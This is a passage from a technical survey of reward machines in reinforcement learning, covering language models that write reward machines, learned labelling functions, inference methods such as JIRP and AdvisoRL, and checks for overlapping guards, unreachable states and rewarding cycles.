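In UnlockPickup, the first machine didn't account for the agent dropping the key after picking it up. It would have stayed in the state for "has the key", just as the coffee machine stays in $u_1$ after a spill. Once a person pointed this out, the model added an edge back to the start with a reward of $-0.1$, which cancels the 0.1 for picking up the key. Without that penalty, the agent could collect the 0.1 repeatedly by dropping the key and picking it up again.

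The machine for KeyCorridor gave the agent too little reward along the way for it to learn. The person advised the model to add intermediate rewards for signs of progress, such as crossing doors or entering new rooms. The model then wrote a machine that worked.

The robot arm had a different problem. It learned to grasp the object but didn't move it to the target. This is a local optimum, a behaviour that small changes make worse even though a very different behaviour would be better. Suppose the machine gives 0.5 for grasping, $-0.5$ for dropping and 1 for placing the object correctly. Early in training, the arm succeeds in 20% of its attempts to move the object and drops it in the rest. Ignoring discounting, an attempt is worth $0.2 \times 1 - 0.8 \times 0.5 = -0.2$ on average, so the arm does better by holding still. If the reward for placing the object is 5, an attempt is worth 0.6. In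 the actual experiment, a person rescaled the rewards for certain events without changing the events.

The paper also includes a short proof that the added rewards don't change the best policy under two conditions. No cycle in the machine may have a positive total reward, and the final reward must be larger than anything the agent can collect without finishing. With discounting, these conditions aren't enough. The earlier coffee machine that gives 0.5 for the pickup and 1 for the delivery meets both, yet it makes the 17-step delivery worth more than the 13-step one. The proof describes the intermediate rewards as potential-based shaping, but true shaping rewards would cancel out by the end of the episode, and these don't. The conditions are still worth checking because they rule out endless loops like the repeated coffee bonus.

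### How often the generated machines are correct

*Ground-Compose-Reinforce* tested whether GPT-4o and o3, a later OpenAI model, could turn descriptions into reward machines. The tasks take place on a grid with a circle and a triangle in each of three colours. Each model made five attempts at each task, and the researchers judged the results by hand:

| Task | GPT-4o | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Red, green and blue triangles in order | 100% | 100% |
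| The same sequence, repeated forever | 100% | 100% |
| Three colours in order, avoiding triangles | 100% | 100% |
| All six objects, reds before blues before greens | 0% | 100% |

The last task needs a machine with 10 states and 18 edges. Twelve edges record progress, and six end the episode when the agent visits a colour too early. Each of GPT-4o's five attempts got about 94% of the edges right, but the one wrong edge changed the rewards, so all five machines were incorrect.

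The test was easier than most real uses would be. The prompt listed the propositions, and the descriptions specified every reward and every way the episode could end. For example, they stated that a visit in the wrong order ends the episode with a reward of 0. A designer who can write such a description has already made most of the decisions. The version published at the NeurIPS conference says only that models can translate plain language into reward machines "in some cases".

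In *RM-VLM*, the model had to choose the propositions as well. Google's Gemma-4-31B did this for 12 tasks, ten times each. In 114 of the 120 attempts, the machine accepted the same sequences of labels as one written by an expert. The other six machines were malformed; some, for example, had guards that allowed two different moves for the same label. When an expert supplied the propositions, all 120 machines were correct.

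These figures come from asking the model to split each task into smaller machines, which a program then combined. The model did much worse when it had to write a single machine for the whole task, using the expert's propositions, and only 87 of the 120 were correct. It failed every time on three of the four robot tasks, all of which allow steps in more than one order. For example, a robot told to open a drawer and a window can start with either. Two small machines can describe this task without listing the possible orders, but a single machine needs a separate path for each.

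A program can detect a malformed machine on its own, but to find an error like GPT-4o's wrong edge it needs a correct machine for comparison. RM-VLM used the expert's machine, which a designer automating the work wouldn't have. The comparison checked only which sequences of up to 15 labels complete the task, so it would have missed badly chosen reward values.

A language model can also judge the machines. In *ARM-FM*, several open models wrote machines for 1,000 tasks, and Qwen3-30B scored them. Larger models scored higher, and Qwen3-32B was among the best. But Qwen3-32B belongs to the same family as the judge, and people didn't check the 1,000 machines. The scores are therefore weaker evidence of how many machines were correct than of the advantage of larger models. Mistral-Small was better at writing the machine's structure than its detector code, so a designer needs to check the two separately.

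### Learning the labels from examples

A robot that sees only images or sensor readings can't use detector code that reads a simulator's state. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* instead trains a neural network to predict from an observation which propositions are true, using recorded episodes in which every step has correct labels. When the designer supplies a reward machine, the agent runs it on the predicted labels and trains on the resulting rewards, without access to the true ones.

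In the robot experiment, the agent controlled a gripper near two drawers and three boxes. The researchers recorded 350 labelled episodes by steering the gripper by hand, and never deliberately used more than one box in an episode. The agent still learned to pick up all three boxes in order, because the reward machine specified the order and the detectors only had to recognise a lifted box.

Random movements almost never lift a box, so the agent also needs a signal of how close it is to success. The method learns one value for making each proposition true and another for making it false, so $n$ propositions take $2n$ values. It can then combine these values for any guard, taking the larger value for "or" and the smaller one for "and". This is only an approximation. Suppose the guard is "red and triangle", and the agent is on a red circle next to a green triangle. Both "red" and "triangle"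 have high values, so the agent appears to be close to success even if the only red triangle is on the other side of the grid. RM-VLM uses the same rule, which sometimes gave misleading rewards.

The experiment also tested a neural network that learned to predict each task's reward directly from the agent's past observations, without a reward machine. The network trained on the same recorded episodes, with rewards calculated for the tasks that the agent would later face. On all three robot tasks, the agent learned to get high predicted rewards, but its true return was zero. The recordings contained no successes for the task of picking up every box, so the network had no example of what to reward in that task.

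An agent could also exploit the learned detectors' errors. It didn't in these tests, where the true return rose along with the reward from the predicted labels. But the agent succeeded only 61% of the time at the hardest robot task, which was to find the green box, opening a drawer if necessary, and lift it. The researchers warn that a precise formal language doesn't help if the detectors attach the wrong meaning to its propositions.

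### Using a vision-language model as the detector

*RM-VLM* needs fewer human labels. It uses a vision-language model, which accepts images and text, to answer a question about each proposition, such as "Is the drawer open?" For the grid and the robot, each question comes with two example images, one for yes and one for no. A smaller network then learns to imitate the answers, because running the large model at every training step would be too slow.

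On the coloured grid, the labels were 99.6% accurate. On images of a robot arm, accuracy depended on the proposition:

| Proposition | How often it is true | Accuracy of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Drawer unlocked | 52% | 98% |
| Window unlocked | 55% | 97% |
| Drawer open | 32% | 75% |
| Window fully open | 36% | 59% |
| Cube in the drawer | 17% | 99% |

For the window, the model did worse than always answering "no", which would be right 64% of the time. The locks were easier because red handles showed when they were engaged.

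The robot still opened both the drawer and the window in 98% of test episodes. The method keeps a belief over machine states and combines the labels with stated physical facts, such as that a locked drawer can't be opened. When the agent treated every label as true, it succeeded 59% of the time.

The agent did worst on the robot task of closing the drawer and window and locking them again. It succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 97% when it had perfect labels. This is the only task that requires recognising that both are closed. Another learning algorithm reached 92% with the vision-language model's labels, so the labels weren't the only reason for the low success rate. In a third environment, a 3D room with boxes and balls, success rates ranged from 56% to 93%, and perfect labels made almost no difference.

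Asking the vision-language model to judge the whole task worked much less well. Agents trained on those rewards succeeded less than half the time on every task except opening the drawer and window. The main problem seems to be memory, because a single image doesn't show what the agent did earlier, whereas a reward machine keeps track of it. One test gave the model the images from a successful episode in random order and had it estimate the agent's progress in each. For "reach a triangle, then a circle", the correlation between its estimates and the true order was 0.54. It rose to 0.99 when the method split the episode at the triangle and had the model judge each part separately. For "reach a red object or a triangle", which doesn't require memory, splitting the question made almost no difference.

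However, the agents in these experiments trained with machines written by experts, not with the 120 generated ones. The results therefore support each half of the method separately, but don't show how often an agent trained from a plain sentence succeeds. The method also needs some correctly labelled episodes to estimate how often the vision-language model is wrong.

### When the model's automaton conflicts with the rewards

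In the methods above, the agent trains on the rewards the generated machine outputs. *Using Large Language Models to Automate and Expedite Reinforcement Learning* (Meshkat Alsadat, Gaglione and colleagues, 2024) gives the language model less control. The environment supplies the true rewards, and the language model only suggests which sequences of events might lead to one.

One method uses GPT-3.5-Turbo to help learn a reward machine for a car that has to turn right at an intersection. The model is prompted as an expert in American traffic rules to list the steps of the turn. In response to further prompts, it matches the steps to a list of propositions and actions, then turns them into the states and transitions of a finite automaton. A separate algorithm searches for the smallest reward machine that fits the rewards observed so far and gives no positive reward for a sequence the automaton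 rejects. The automaton speeds up learning by ruling out many possible machines.

The two sources conflict when the agent receives a positive reward for a sequence that the automaton rejects. Suppose the language model writes an automaton that wrongly requires the agent to collect mail as well as coffee. An agent that delivers only the coffee receives a reward of 1, but the automaton rejects the sequence. The method adds the sequence to the prompt and has the language model generate a new automaton. It then learns a new reward machine and resets the agent's estimates. The method can request only a limited number of new automata. After that, it ignores the automaton and learns from the rewards alone.

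This test catches only automata that reject sequences they should accept. An automaton that omits the ban on decorations accepts too many, and no reward can contradict it, because accepting a sequence means only that it might earn a reward. The omission is fairly harmless here, because if the agent breaks a decoration, makes a delivery and gets no reward, the learned machine has to match that result. A wrong automaton therefore slows learning but doesn't permanently change what the agent is rewarded for.

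Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues report that their method sped up learning by 30% in two case studies. But the method requires an environment that already gives the right rewards, and designers often want a language model to write the reward machine because they don't have those rewards.

### How much to trust a generated machine

Using a language model to write reward machines saves work. GPT-4o wrote a usable machine for the Minecraft-like world without human help, and in UnlockPickup and KeyCorridor a person could fix the machine with a short comment in plain language. A neural network that predicts rewards has no states or edges to inspect, and retraining it takes more work than writing a comment.

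But readable output helps only if the reader notices what is wrong. In the capture-the-flag study described earlier, people usually did not notice when a specification allowed their team to lose. A generated machine may be even harder to review, because it comes complete, with sensible names and a description of every state.

The fault that a reader is most likely to miss is the absence of a prohibition that nobody wrote down. RM-VLM prompts the model to include only propositions that the tasks need and to describe only events and conditions that the tasks mention. This keeps the machine small, but "deliver coffee to the office" then produces no proposition for decorations. The descriptions used to test GPT-4o and o3 stated their prohibitions explicitly. None of these papers seems to report testing whether a model adds a prohibition that the designer forgot.

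A critic model may not help much with this. Suppose the generator omits the decorations in one machine out of five, and a critic has a 50% chance of detecting the omission in each of three rounds. If the critic's misses are independent, the fault remains in $0.2 \times 0.5^3 = 2.5\%$ of machines. If the critic misses the omission for the same reason the generator made it, the fault remains in all 20%. The true figure is probably in between, and will be closer to 20% when the two models are the same or had similar training. A person had to point out the dropped key in UnlockPickup even though a critic was available.

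Before the model writes the machine, a designer could reduce this risk by asking it to list everything the agent might damage or disturb. Crossing items off this list is easier than noticing that a proposition is missing from a finished machine.

These papers don't cover the strongest current models. Their commercial models are GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o and o3, and their newest model of any kind, Gemma-4-31B, is much smaller than the leading systems of 2026. Newer models will probably make fewer mistakes like GPT-4o's wrong edge, which o3 avoided. They may also be better at predicting that a designer wouldn't want a vase broken. But no model can infer from "deliver coffee to the office" how much delay a particular designer would accept to avoid breaking the vase.

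## Learning a reward machine from experience and revising it

If the environment already gives the agent rewards, a program can learn a reward machine by searching for one that would have given the same rewards, and searching again whenever a new reward doesn't fit. This suits a designer who can score the agent's attempts but can't write down the states and guards that explain the scores. If there are no rewards, a program can sometimes infer a machine from an expert's behaviour.

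### Joint inference

Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019), in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced JIRP, which trains the agent and corrects the machine in one loop:

1. Start with any hypothesis machine, such as one with a single state.
2. Train the agent for one episode with QRM, the early version of CRM, using the hypothesis.
3. Compare the rewards from the environment with the rewards that the hypothesis gives for the same labels. If they match at every step, return to step 2.
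4. If they differ anywhere, store the episode's labels and rewards as a counterexample.
5. Find the smallest machine that reproduces the rewards in every stored counterexample, reset the agent's estimates and return to step 2.

Step 5 uses a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values satisfying a logical formula. The formula has a variable for each possible transition, such as "coffee leads from state 1 to state 2", and has a solution only if some machine with $k$ states fits the stored traces. The search tries $k = 1$, then 2, and so on until it finds a solution. The underlying problem is NP-complete, so the search can become very slow on large tasks.

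The machine has to be small to be useful. A machine with a separate state for every step of every stored trace would always fit those traces, but it would not generalize to new ones.

### The coffee task, one counterexample at a time

Take the corridor square from the first section, with the coffee station to the west, the office to the east and a decoration to the north. Suppose there is a wall to the south, and that an agent that walks into it stays in the corridor with an empty label. The environment gives a reward of 1 for a delivery and then ends the episode. JIRP might go through these hypotheses (an illustration, not a published run):

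| Hypothesis | Labels that contradict it | Observed rewards |
|---|---|---|
| One state, always pays 0 | {coffee}, { }, {office} | 0, 0, 1 |
| One state, pays 1 for every office visit | {office}, { }, {office}, ... | 0, 0, 0, ... |
| Two states, ignores coffee and switches state on every plain step | { }, {office}, ... | 0, 0, ... |

After the first delivery, one state is still enough, because nothing in that trace shows that the coffee mattered. The agent therefore learns to walk straight into the office, which produces the next counterexample. The machine then needs two states, because "office" must give a reward of 1 in one trace and 0 in the other.

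Two different machines of that size fit the first two traces. In the correct one, coffee moves the machine from $u_0$ to $u_1$, and the office gives reward only in $u_1$. In the other, the odd machine in the last row, an office visit without reward also switches the state. If the solver returns the odd machine, the agent learns to bump into the wall and then enter the office. It gets no reward, and that trace rules out every arrangement of coffee, office and plain steps except the correct one. The traces still don't show what a second coffee pickup does, so the solver may need another counterexample to determine that.

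The machine JIRP learns depends on how the environment treats decorations. If breaking one ends the episode with reward 0, no trace continues past that point, so two states are still enough and the learned machine has no rejecting state. The agent avoids decorations in training only because breaking one ends the episode. If a designer reused the machine on a robot that can keep going after breaking a vase, it could reward deliveries made after the break.

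Now suppose the episode continues after a broken decoration, but all later rewards are 0. The trace {coffee}, { }, {decoration}, { }, {office} then earns nothing. A two-state machine can still explain this trace if a decoration sends it back to $u_0$, as though the agent had dropped its cup. The solver needs a third state only after the agent breaks a decoration, fetches a second coffee and gets no reward for delivering it.

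### What the convergence guarantee assumes

Xu and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, JIRP eventually finds a machine that gives the correct reward for every label sequence the environment can produce, and an optimal policy for that machine. The true machine always fits the stored traces, so the smallest fitting machine never has more states than the true one. Only finitely many machines of that size can be built from the observed rewards, and each counterexample permanently rules out the current hypothesis, so the corrections must eventually stop.

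The proof makes several assumptions:

- The rewards depend on the labels in a way that a finite-state machine can reproduce exactly, with no noise in either.
- The environment has finitely many states, and the agent stores its estimates in a table.
- The agent never stops exploring, so it has some chance of trying every action.
- The solver always returns a smallest machine.
- Episodes are long enough to reveal every difference between the hypothesis and the true machine.

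For an environment with $n$ states and a true machine with $m$ states, the theorem requires episodes of at least $2^{n+1}(m+1) - 1$ steps. On an office map of 108 squares with a four-state machine, that is about $3 \times 10^{33}$ steps, while Xu and colleagues used 1,000. The theorem's figure is far larger than necessary, because any episode that exposes a wrong hypothesis can be shortened by cutting out every loop that returns to the same square, true machine state and hypothesis state. The shortened episode still exposes the error and has at most $108 \times 4 \times 4 = 1{,}728$ steps.

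The experiments also used a faster method in place of the SAT solver. It gives every step of the stored traces its own state, then merges states as long as the machine still fits the rewards. The result may not be the smallest machine, so the guarantee no longer applies, but the agents still learned well. In the office, JIRP reached the best policy within 150,000 steps. A hierarchical method and Q-learning with a record of which labels had occurred both got only 60% of the best average reward in 200,000 steps.

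In another test, a car had to follow right-of-way rules. JIRP learned the task within 100,000 steps, while the other two methods still earned almost nothing after as many as two million. The reward machine JIRP learned in a typical run differed from the true one, but the two agreed on every label sequence that could occur on that map.

### Other ways to learn a machine

JIRP looks for a machine that fits the rewards, but that machine may not give the agent the memory it needs. Neider, Gaglione and colleagues encountered this problem in *Advice-Guided Reinforcement Learning in a non-Markovian Environment*, with a taxi that had to take a passenger from A to B. One label meant "at B with the passenger", which is true exactly when the task succeeds. The smallest machine gave a reward of 1 for that label. It predicted every reward correctly, so no counterexample appeared, but it didn't help the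 agent keep track of the passenger, and the agent never reached the best reward.

Toro Icarte and colleagues' 2019 method for partially observable environments avoids this by learning which label sequences can occur, whatever their rewards. In the earlier cookie example, it is useful for such a machine to record which room the agent has already checked, because that affects what the agent can see next.

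Furelos-Blanco and colleagues learn machines with ILASP, the program Prob-IRM also uses. The number of guard conditions ILASP has to consider grows with the square of the number of states, so larger machines quickly become hard to learn. With eight propositions and at most one edge between any two states, a four-state machine has 96 possible guard conditions and a ten-state machine has 1,152.

Ardon, Parac and colleagues (2025), in *FORM*, reduce the number of states by allowing guards such as "every yellow checkpoint visited" or "any blue checkpoint". They compared this with Furelos-Blanco's method on a grid of coloured checkpoints:

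| Task | FORM | Furelos-Blanco's method |
|---|---|---|
| All yellow checkpoints, then the goal | learned it faster | learned it |
| Any green checkpoint except one, then the goal, avoiding lava | learned it | learned it about as fast |
| Any blue checkpoint, all yellow ones, checkpoint 7, then the goal | learned it | timed out |

FORM machines also transfer well. Reusing a machine learned with two yellow checkpoints, along with its policies, sped up training on maps with four and six. But the agent still has to remember which yellow checkpoints it has visited, so FORM adds a yes-or-no value for each one to the agent's observation. With six checkpoints, these values have 64 possible combinations within a single machine state.

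All of these methods need a labelling function. Dewidar and Umili (2025), in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, train the labelling function and the machine together as one neural network. The network predicts the reward at each step of an episode, and training adjusts the labelling function, transitions and rewards to reduce the prediction error. On tasks with coordinates or images as input, agents using these machines generally did better than agents with recurrent networks, with five runs per task. The advantage was largest on tasks with something to avoid, perhaps because each violation immediately gave a negative reward. The experiments assumed that the designer knows how many events matter. The learned events also have no names, so anyone reading the machine has to work out what each one means.

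### When the observed reward is wrong

JIRP corrects its machine only against the observed rewards. If those rewards are wrong, it will reproduce the error faithfully.

Suppose the reward comes from a program whose author forgot about decorations. The agent gets a reward of 1 for every coffee delivery, even if it breaks a vase on the way. A two-state machine that ignores decorations fits every trace, and no further trace will contradict it. If the program also gives a reward of 0.2 for every coffee pickup, the learned machine will do the same, and the agent may collect coffee forever. The convergence theorem still holds in both cases, because its "true machine" is whichever machine matches the environment's rewards. The same would happen if a person scored the episodes using a camera that didn't show the vase.

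Learning a machine does at least turn a fault in the reward code into an edge that the designer can see and change.

Wrong labels cause a different problem, because there may be no machine that fits. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies in Environments with Partially Known Semantics* (Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example where the agent wrongly detects an office on the square next to the real one. Suppose an agent with coffee reaches the false office. If it walks into a wall and stays there, the next label is {office} and the reward is 0. If it moves to the real office, the next label is also {office}, but the reward is 1. A deterministic machine can't give different rewards for the same sequence of labels.

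Their method keeps the probability that each proposition holds on each square, updates it with new sensor readings, and learns the machine from the most likely labels. They prove that it eventually finds a correct machine if the episodes are long enough and, after some point, its estimated labels are more likely to be right than wrong. Prob-IRM instead learns a machine that may leave some traces unexplained.

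### Advice that may be wrong

A designer could start JIRP with a machine that they or a language model drafted. But after the first counterexample, the solver builds a new machine from the stored traces alone, discarding the whole draft. If a four-state machine for the coffee task had one wrong guard, JIRP might replace it with a one-state machine that fits a single trace.

AdvisoRL, an algorithm by Neider and colleagues, extends JIRP with advice from the designer, written as a set of automata. Each automaton accepts the label sequences that might earn a positive reward and rejects those that must not. The solver searches for the smallest machine that fits both the stored traces and all of the advice. The advice doesn't have to describe the whole task. For example, "the agent must visit the coffee station at some point" already rules out many wrong machines.

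They tested this on an office map where the agent had to visit b, d, b again and then g, with 30 runs for each piece of advice. The steps and times below are medians, and the last column is an average:

| Visits required by the advice | Training steps to the best policy | Time spent finding machines | Machines inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| no advice | 454,500 | 149 seconds | 6.1 |
| b | 307,500 | 13.9 seconds | 5.0 |
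| b, d | 189,000 | 1.7 seconds | 3.2 |
| b, d, b | 144,000 | 0.7 seconds | 2.3 |
| b, d, b, g | 142,500 | 0.5 seconds | 2.0 |

Advice that named only the first step of the task was still useful. Advice that named only the last step, g, also reduced the number of training steps but increased the time spent finding machines.

AdvisoRL detects bad advice when the agent earns a positive reward for a sequence that an advice automaton rejects. It then deletes that automaton and infers a new reward machine from the stored traces and the remaining advice. Neider and colleagues report that AdvisoRL quickly dropped incorrect advice and still found the best policy, but they give no figures for how much training this took.

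The harm from wrong advice probably depends on how soon the agent happens to contradict it. In the earlier example, the automaton wrongly requires mail as well as coffee. If the agent picks up mail on its first few deliveries, the solver can build a machine that requires mail, and the agent learns to make the detour every time. It discovers the mistake only when it delivers coffee without mail while exploring. It then needs a new machine and may have to relearn some of its estimates.

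AdvisoRL deletes the whole of a contradicted automaton, even if part of it was right, so it's safer to give advice in small pieces. If one automaton requires coffee and another requires mail, the algorithm can drop the mail requirement and keep the coffee requirement. As with the automata from GPT-3.5-Turbo, advice that is too permissive is never dropped.

### Noisy rewards

JIRP requires the machine to reproduce every reward exactly, which fails if the rewards vary at random. Suppose each coffee delivery gives a random reward between 0.9 and 1.1. One delivery has the labels {coffee}, { }, {office} and a reward of 0.93. Another has one more { } step and a reward of 1.04. To reproduce both rewards, the machine has to track the extra step, even though that step is irrelevant to the task. Later deliveries can force JIRP to add more states. If the agent repeats the first route and gets 1.08,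 no machine can reproduce both 0.93 and 1.08 for the same labels.

*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* solves this by putting a probability distribution on each edge instead of a number. The designer supplies a bound $\epsilon$ on how far a reward can be from its average. A machine fits a trace if every observed reward is within $\epsilon$ of the average on its edge. When a trace doesn't fit, the algorithm first tries to change the averages without changing the graph, and searches for a new graph only if that fails. It then sets each average halfway between the highest and lowest rewards observed on that edge, which assumes the noise is symmetric.

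The paper compares this algorithm with JIRP and with a simpler method that replays each counterexample several times and averages the rewards, over ten runs each. In a mining task where the price of ore varied, the new algorithm reached the best policy fastest, while JIRP kept building larger machines until it ran out of time. In a farming task with random growing conditions, JIRP timed out again, and the averaging method got stuck because the agent rarely saw the same sequence twice. Without noise, all three did equally well.

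The guarantee for stochastic machines requires that any two reward distributions that fit inside the same window of width $2\epsilon$ have the same average. Otherwise, the algorithm could mistake a real difference between rewards for noise. Suppose $\epsilon = 0.2$, and the environment gives a reward of 0.1 for the first mail pickup and 0 for later ones. These rewards break the condition. If nothing else in the task depends on mail, a machine that uses the same edge for every pickup fits the traces, and the algorithm sets that edge's average reward to 0.05. The learned machine then rewards every pickup, while the environment rewards only the first.

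Allowing for noise also doesn't correct rewards that are consistently wrong. The same paper cites a 2017 impossibility result by Everitt and others for learning from rewards that may be corrupted arbitrarily.

### Learning from an expert's behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers rewards from an expert's behaviour. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) applies it to reward machines. The learner knows the environment, the labels and how likely the expert is to take each action on each square after each history of labels. It doesn't see the rewards or the machine state.

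The expert in this theory maximises its return plus a bonus for acting randomly. It therefore takes every action some of the time, but favours the better ones more strongly when the difference in return is larger.

In the corridor, the coffee expert mostly goes west at the start and mostly east after {coffee}, { }. It is on the same square both times, so the two histories must lead to different machine states. The method collects all such pairs and uses a SAT solver to find the smallest graph in which the two histories in each pair lead to different states. It then calculates rewards that make the expert's behaviour optimal.

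Shehab and colleagues prove that histories of up to $|S|u_{\max}^2$ labels are enough, where $|S|$ is the number of environment states and $u_{\max}$ is an upper limit on the number of machine states. For a patrol task with 16 squares and four machine states, that bound is 256 labels. In practice, histories of six labels were enough to recover the patrol machine, except for the names of its states.

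*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) also removes the labelling function, so the solver has to group the squares into events as well as find the machine. On a 4-by-4 warehouse map, it correctly separated the pickup square, the drop-off square and a danger zone from plain floor. Like the neural machines, the solver can't name the groups.

Comparing every pair of histories takes a lot of memory. For the patrol task, histories of up to nine steps gave 414 million pairs that had to lead to different states, and storing them took about 25 GB. To reduce this, the method can choose which histories to ask about, looking for pairs that about half of the remaining candidate machines send to the same state and half send to different states. If the expert acts differently after the two histories, about half of the candidates are eliminated. Choosing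 histories this way cut the memory for the pairs to 0.15 GB and the running time by about half.

Shehab and colleagues describe this as a foundational step, not a practical system. The method assumes a small set of states and actions and exact knowledge of an optimal expert's policy. An expert's bad habits would also mislead the learner. For example, if the expert routinely walks over decorations, the learner will infer a machine that permits this.

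### Machines that no behaviour can tell apart

Knowing the expert's policy perfectly isn't always enough to identify the reward machine. Shehab and colleagues call two machines policy-equivalent in a labelled environment if their optimal policies behave identically after every history that can occur there. A learner can't distinguish such machines by observing optimal behaviour in that environment, however much it sees.

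Some of these differences are harmless. For example, the coffee machine and its version with potential-based shaping are policy-equivalent in any building. Multiplying all rewards by 10 is also harmless for an ordinary agent, but it would make the expert in these papers act less randomly, so a learner could detect the difference.

Other differences matter more. In one of the 2025 examples, a robot stacks blocks into arrangement a and then b. If it passes through a forbidden arrangement d, it gets a reward of 0.2 and then nothing more. If it succeeds, it gets 1 on every step forever. Either way, its actions no longer affect its reward, so it acts completely at random. The learner therefore can't tell success from a violation by the behaviour that follows. More than 1,000 graphs with up to four machine states fit the expert's behaviour. When limited to three states, the method found a machine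 that also fits but doesn't distinguish success from violation.

Policy-equivalent reward machines can lead to different behaviour in a new environment, because policy equivalence covers only the histories that were possible in the old one. If the expert works in a building without decorations, a reward machine for the coffee task leads to the same behaviour whether or not it includes a rule against stepping on them. If someone then puts a vase on the shortest route, an agent trained with the rule goes around it, while an agent trained without the rule walks over it.

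Learning from an ordinary expert's route leaves even more undetermined. In the building used earlier, an observer who sees the expert take the safe route can't tell whether the penalty for breaking a decoration is 0.25 or 0.5. The two penalties lead to different behavior only when the locked door makes that route longer. An agent retrained with the 0.25 penalty then breaks the decoration, while one retrained with the 0.5 penalty still goes around it.

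## Checking a reward machine before training

A designer can find many of the faults described so far without training an agent. The quickest checks need only the machine, and a program can run them in a few seconds. Others need example traces, a second description of the task or a model of the environment. The checks below are ordered roughly by how much human and computing time they take.

### Guards that overlap or leave gaps

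For every label, exactly one guard out of each working state must be true.

Suppose a designer gives $u_0$ an edge to $u_1$ with the guard "coffee" and an edge to the rejecting state with the guard "decoration". The label {coffee, decoration} satisfies both guards. If the program tests edges in the order the designer wrote them, that order determines whether the machine moves to $u_1$ or to the rejecting state. The empty label satisfies neither guard, so the machine has no transition for plain floor.

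Trying every label works for three propositions but not for 40, which give about a trillion labels. The designer can instead ask a SAT solver, the kind of program JIRP uses, for a label that breaks the rule:

- For an overlap, the formula joins two guards with "and": $\text{coffee} \wedge \text{decoration}$.
- For a gap, it joins the negations of all the guards: $\neg\text{coffee} \wedge \neg\text{decoration}$.

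Both formulas have solutions here, and each solution is a label the designer can look at. The solver sets one proposition at a time, works out what follows, and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. If the designer corrects the first guard to "coffee and no decoration", the overlap formula requires "decoration" to be both true and false, so the solver can stop without considering the other propositions. Some formulas still take exponential time, but most guards are short. A state with $k$ guards needs $k(k-1)/2$ overlap tests and one gap test, so the coffee machine needs eight tests.

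Two overlapping edges to the same state can also conflict if their rewards differ. This can happen in the edge format of *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, where every edge has its own reward, but not in the definition by Parac and colleagues, where the reward depends only on the machine states before and after the step.

The designer could add a constraint that no square on the office map has two marks, and the solver would no longer find an overlap. Fixing the guard is safer, because the overlap would matter again if someone put a vase on the same square as the coffee machine.

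### States the machine can't reach

A designer who renames a machine state but forgets to update one edge can make the accepting state unreachable. To detect this, a program starts at $u_0$, follows every edge whose guard some label satisfies, and marks each state it reaches. If the accepting state stays unmarked, no episode can succeed. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of reachability analysis as a common part of model checking, which explores every possible execution of a system to test whether it meets a specification.

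It's worth running the search from every working state and also checking whether it can reach the rejecting state. In the machine without decoration guards in $u_1$, the agent can fail from $u_0$ but not from $u_1$. Some rules apply to only part of a task, but the designer should be able to explain why an agent with coffee can no longer fail.

The search doesn't detect that the final guard, "coffee and office", is too strict, because {coffee, office} is a possible label even though no square produces it. A second search, using only the nine labels that occur on the map, shows that the accepting state can't be reached.

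### Cycles that give reward

The designer should find each cycle in the machine with a positive total reward and write down why it is there. The simulated running robot earns a reward for each lap because its task is to run laps. In the coffee machine that gives 0.2 for every pickup, the edge from $u_1$ back to itself has no such justification.

The number of cycles can grow exponentially with the number of states, so listing them all may take too long. The Bellman–Ford algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, can detect a cycle with positive total reward without listing them. The program negates every reward and treats the result as a distance, so each trip around such a cycle makes the path shorter. The algorithm detects this in time proportional to the number of states times the number of edges.

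This check ignores discounting, so it can miss a loop that gains a small reward. In the corrected UnlockPickup machine, the 0.1 for picking up the key and the $-0.1$ for dropping it add up to zero. But with $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that drops the key one step after picking it up gains $0.1 - 0.09 = 0.01$. Repeating this forever is worth about 0.05, which is harmless if finishing the task is worth much more.

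The check also flags some correct machines. With potential-based shaping, the coffee machine gives the agent a reward of 0.09 for every step it stands still in $u_0$, although the shaping leaves the best policies unchanged. The designer should therefore check the machine before adding shaping.

### Example traces

The checks so far don't use any information about what the designer wants. To add some, the designer can write short traces, decide by hand how each should end, and run them through the machine:

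| Trace | Correct ending | A fault that changes the ending |
|---|---|---|
| {coffee}, { }, {office} | success | final guard "coffee and office" |
| {office} | unfinished | $u_0$ and $u_1$ merged into one state |
| {coffee}, {decoration} | failure | no decoration guards in $u_1$ |
| {coffee}, {office, decoration} | failure | final guard "office" alone |
| {coffee}, {coffee}, {office} | success | second pickup leads back to $u_0$ |

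It helps to write down the expected reward as well. A machine that gives 0.2 for every pickup ends the last trace correctly, but the rewards add up to 1.4 instead of 1.

A designer can test whether the examples are thorough enough by adding errors to the machine and checking whether the examples catch them. In the coffee machine, each of the six rows could lead to any of three wrong states, which gives 18 faulty versions. The five traces above catch 13 of them (calculated here as an illustration). They miss every change to the row for decorations in $u_0$, because no trace breaks a decoration before picking up coffee. Adding three traces catches the other five versions: ({decoration}), ({ }, {office}) and ({coffee}, { }).

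Software engineers call this mutation testing. *Formal Specification and Testing for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applied it to ordinary reinforcement learning code, and *Testing and Symbolic Analysis For Reinforcement Learning* (Ghaffari, 2024) gives the detailed results. On eight small problems, including a maze and a braking car, the tests caught 167 of 194 valid mutants, and at least 90% in six of the eight. Some tests applied to any problem, such as one that required every state of the environment to have an observation. Others were specific to a problem, such as one that checked that braking can't make a car moving forward go backward. The general tests alone caught almost half of the mutants. Mutants often survived because the automatically generated test data didn't include extreme values.

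The same division applies to reward machines, although that study didn't test them. Anyone can run the guard, reachability and cycle checks on any machine, but they need to know the task to write example traces.

"Unfinished" sometimes needs to be split into more specific verdicts. The Runtime Monitoring Language, which Donnelly and colleagues use, has four verdicts: true, currently true, currently false and false. "Currently true" means that the trace satisfies the specification so far but a later event could change that. To choose between "true" and "currently true" for the trace {coffee}, { }, {office}, a designer must decide whether breaking a decoration after the delivery would still violate the specification.

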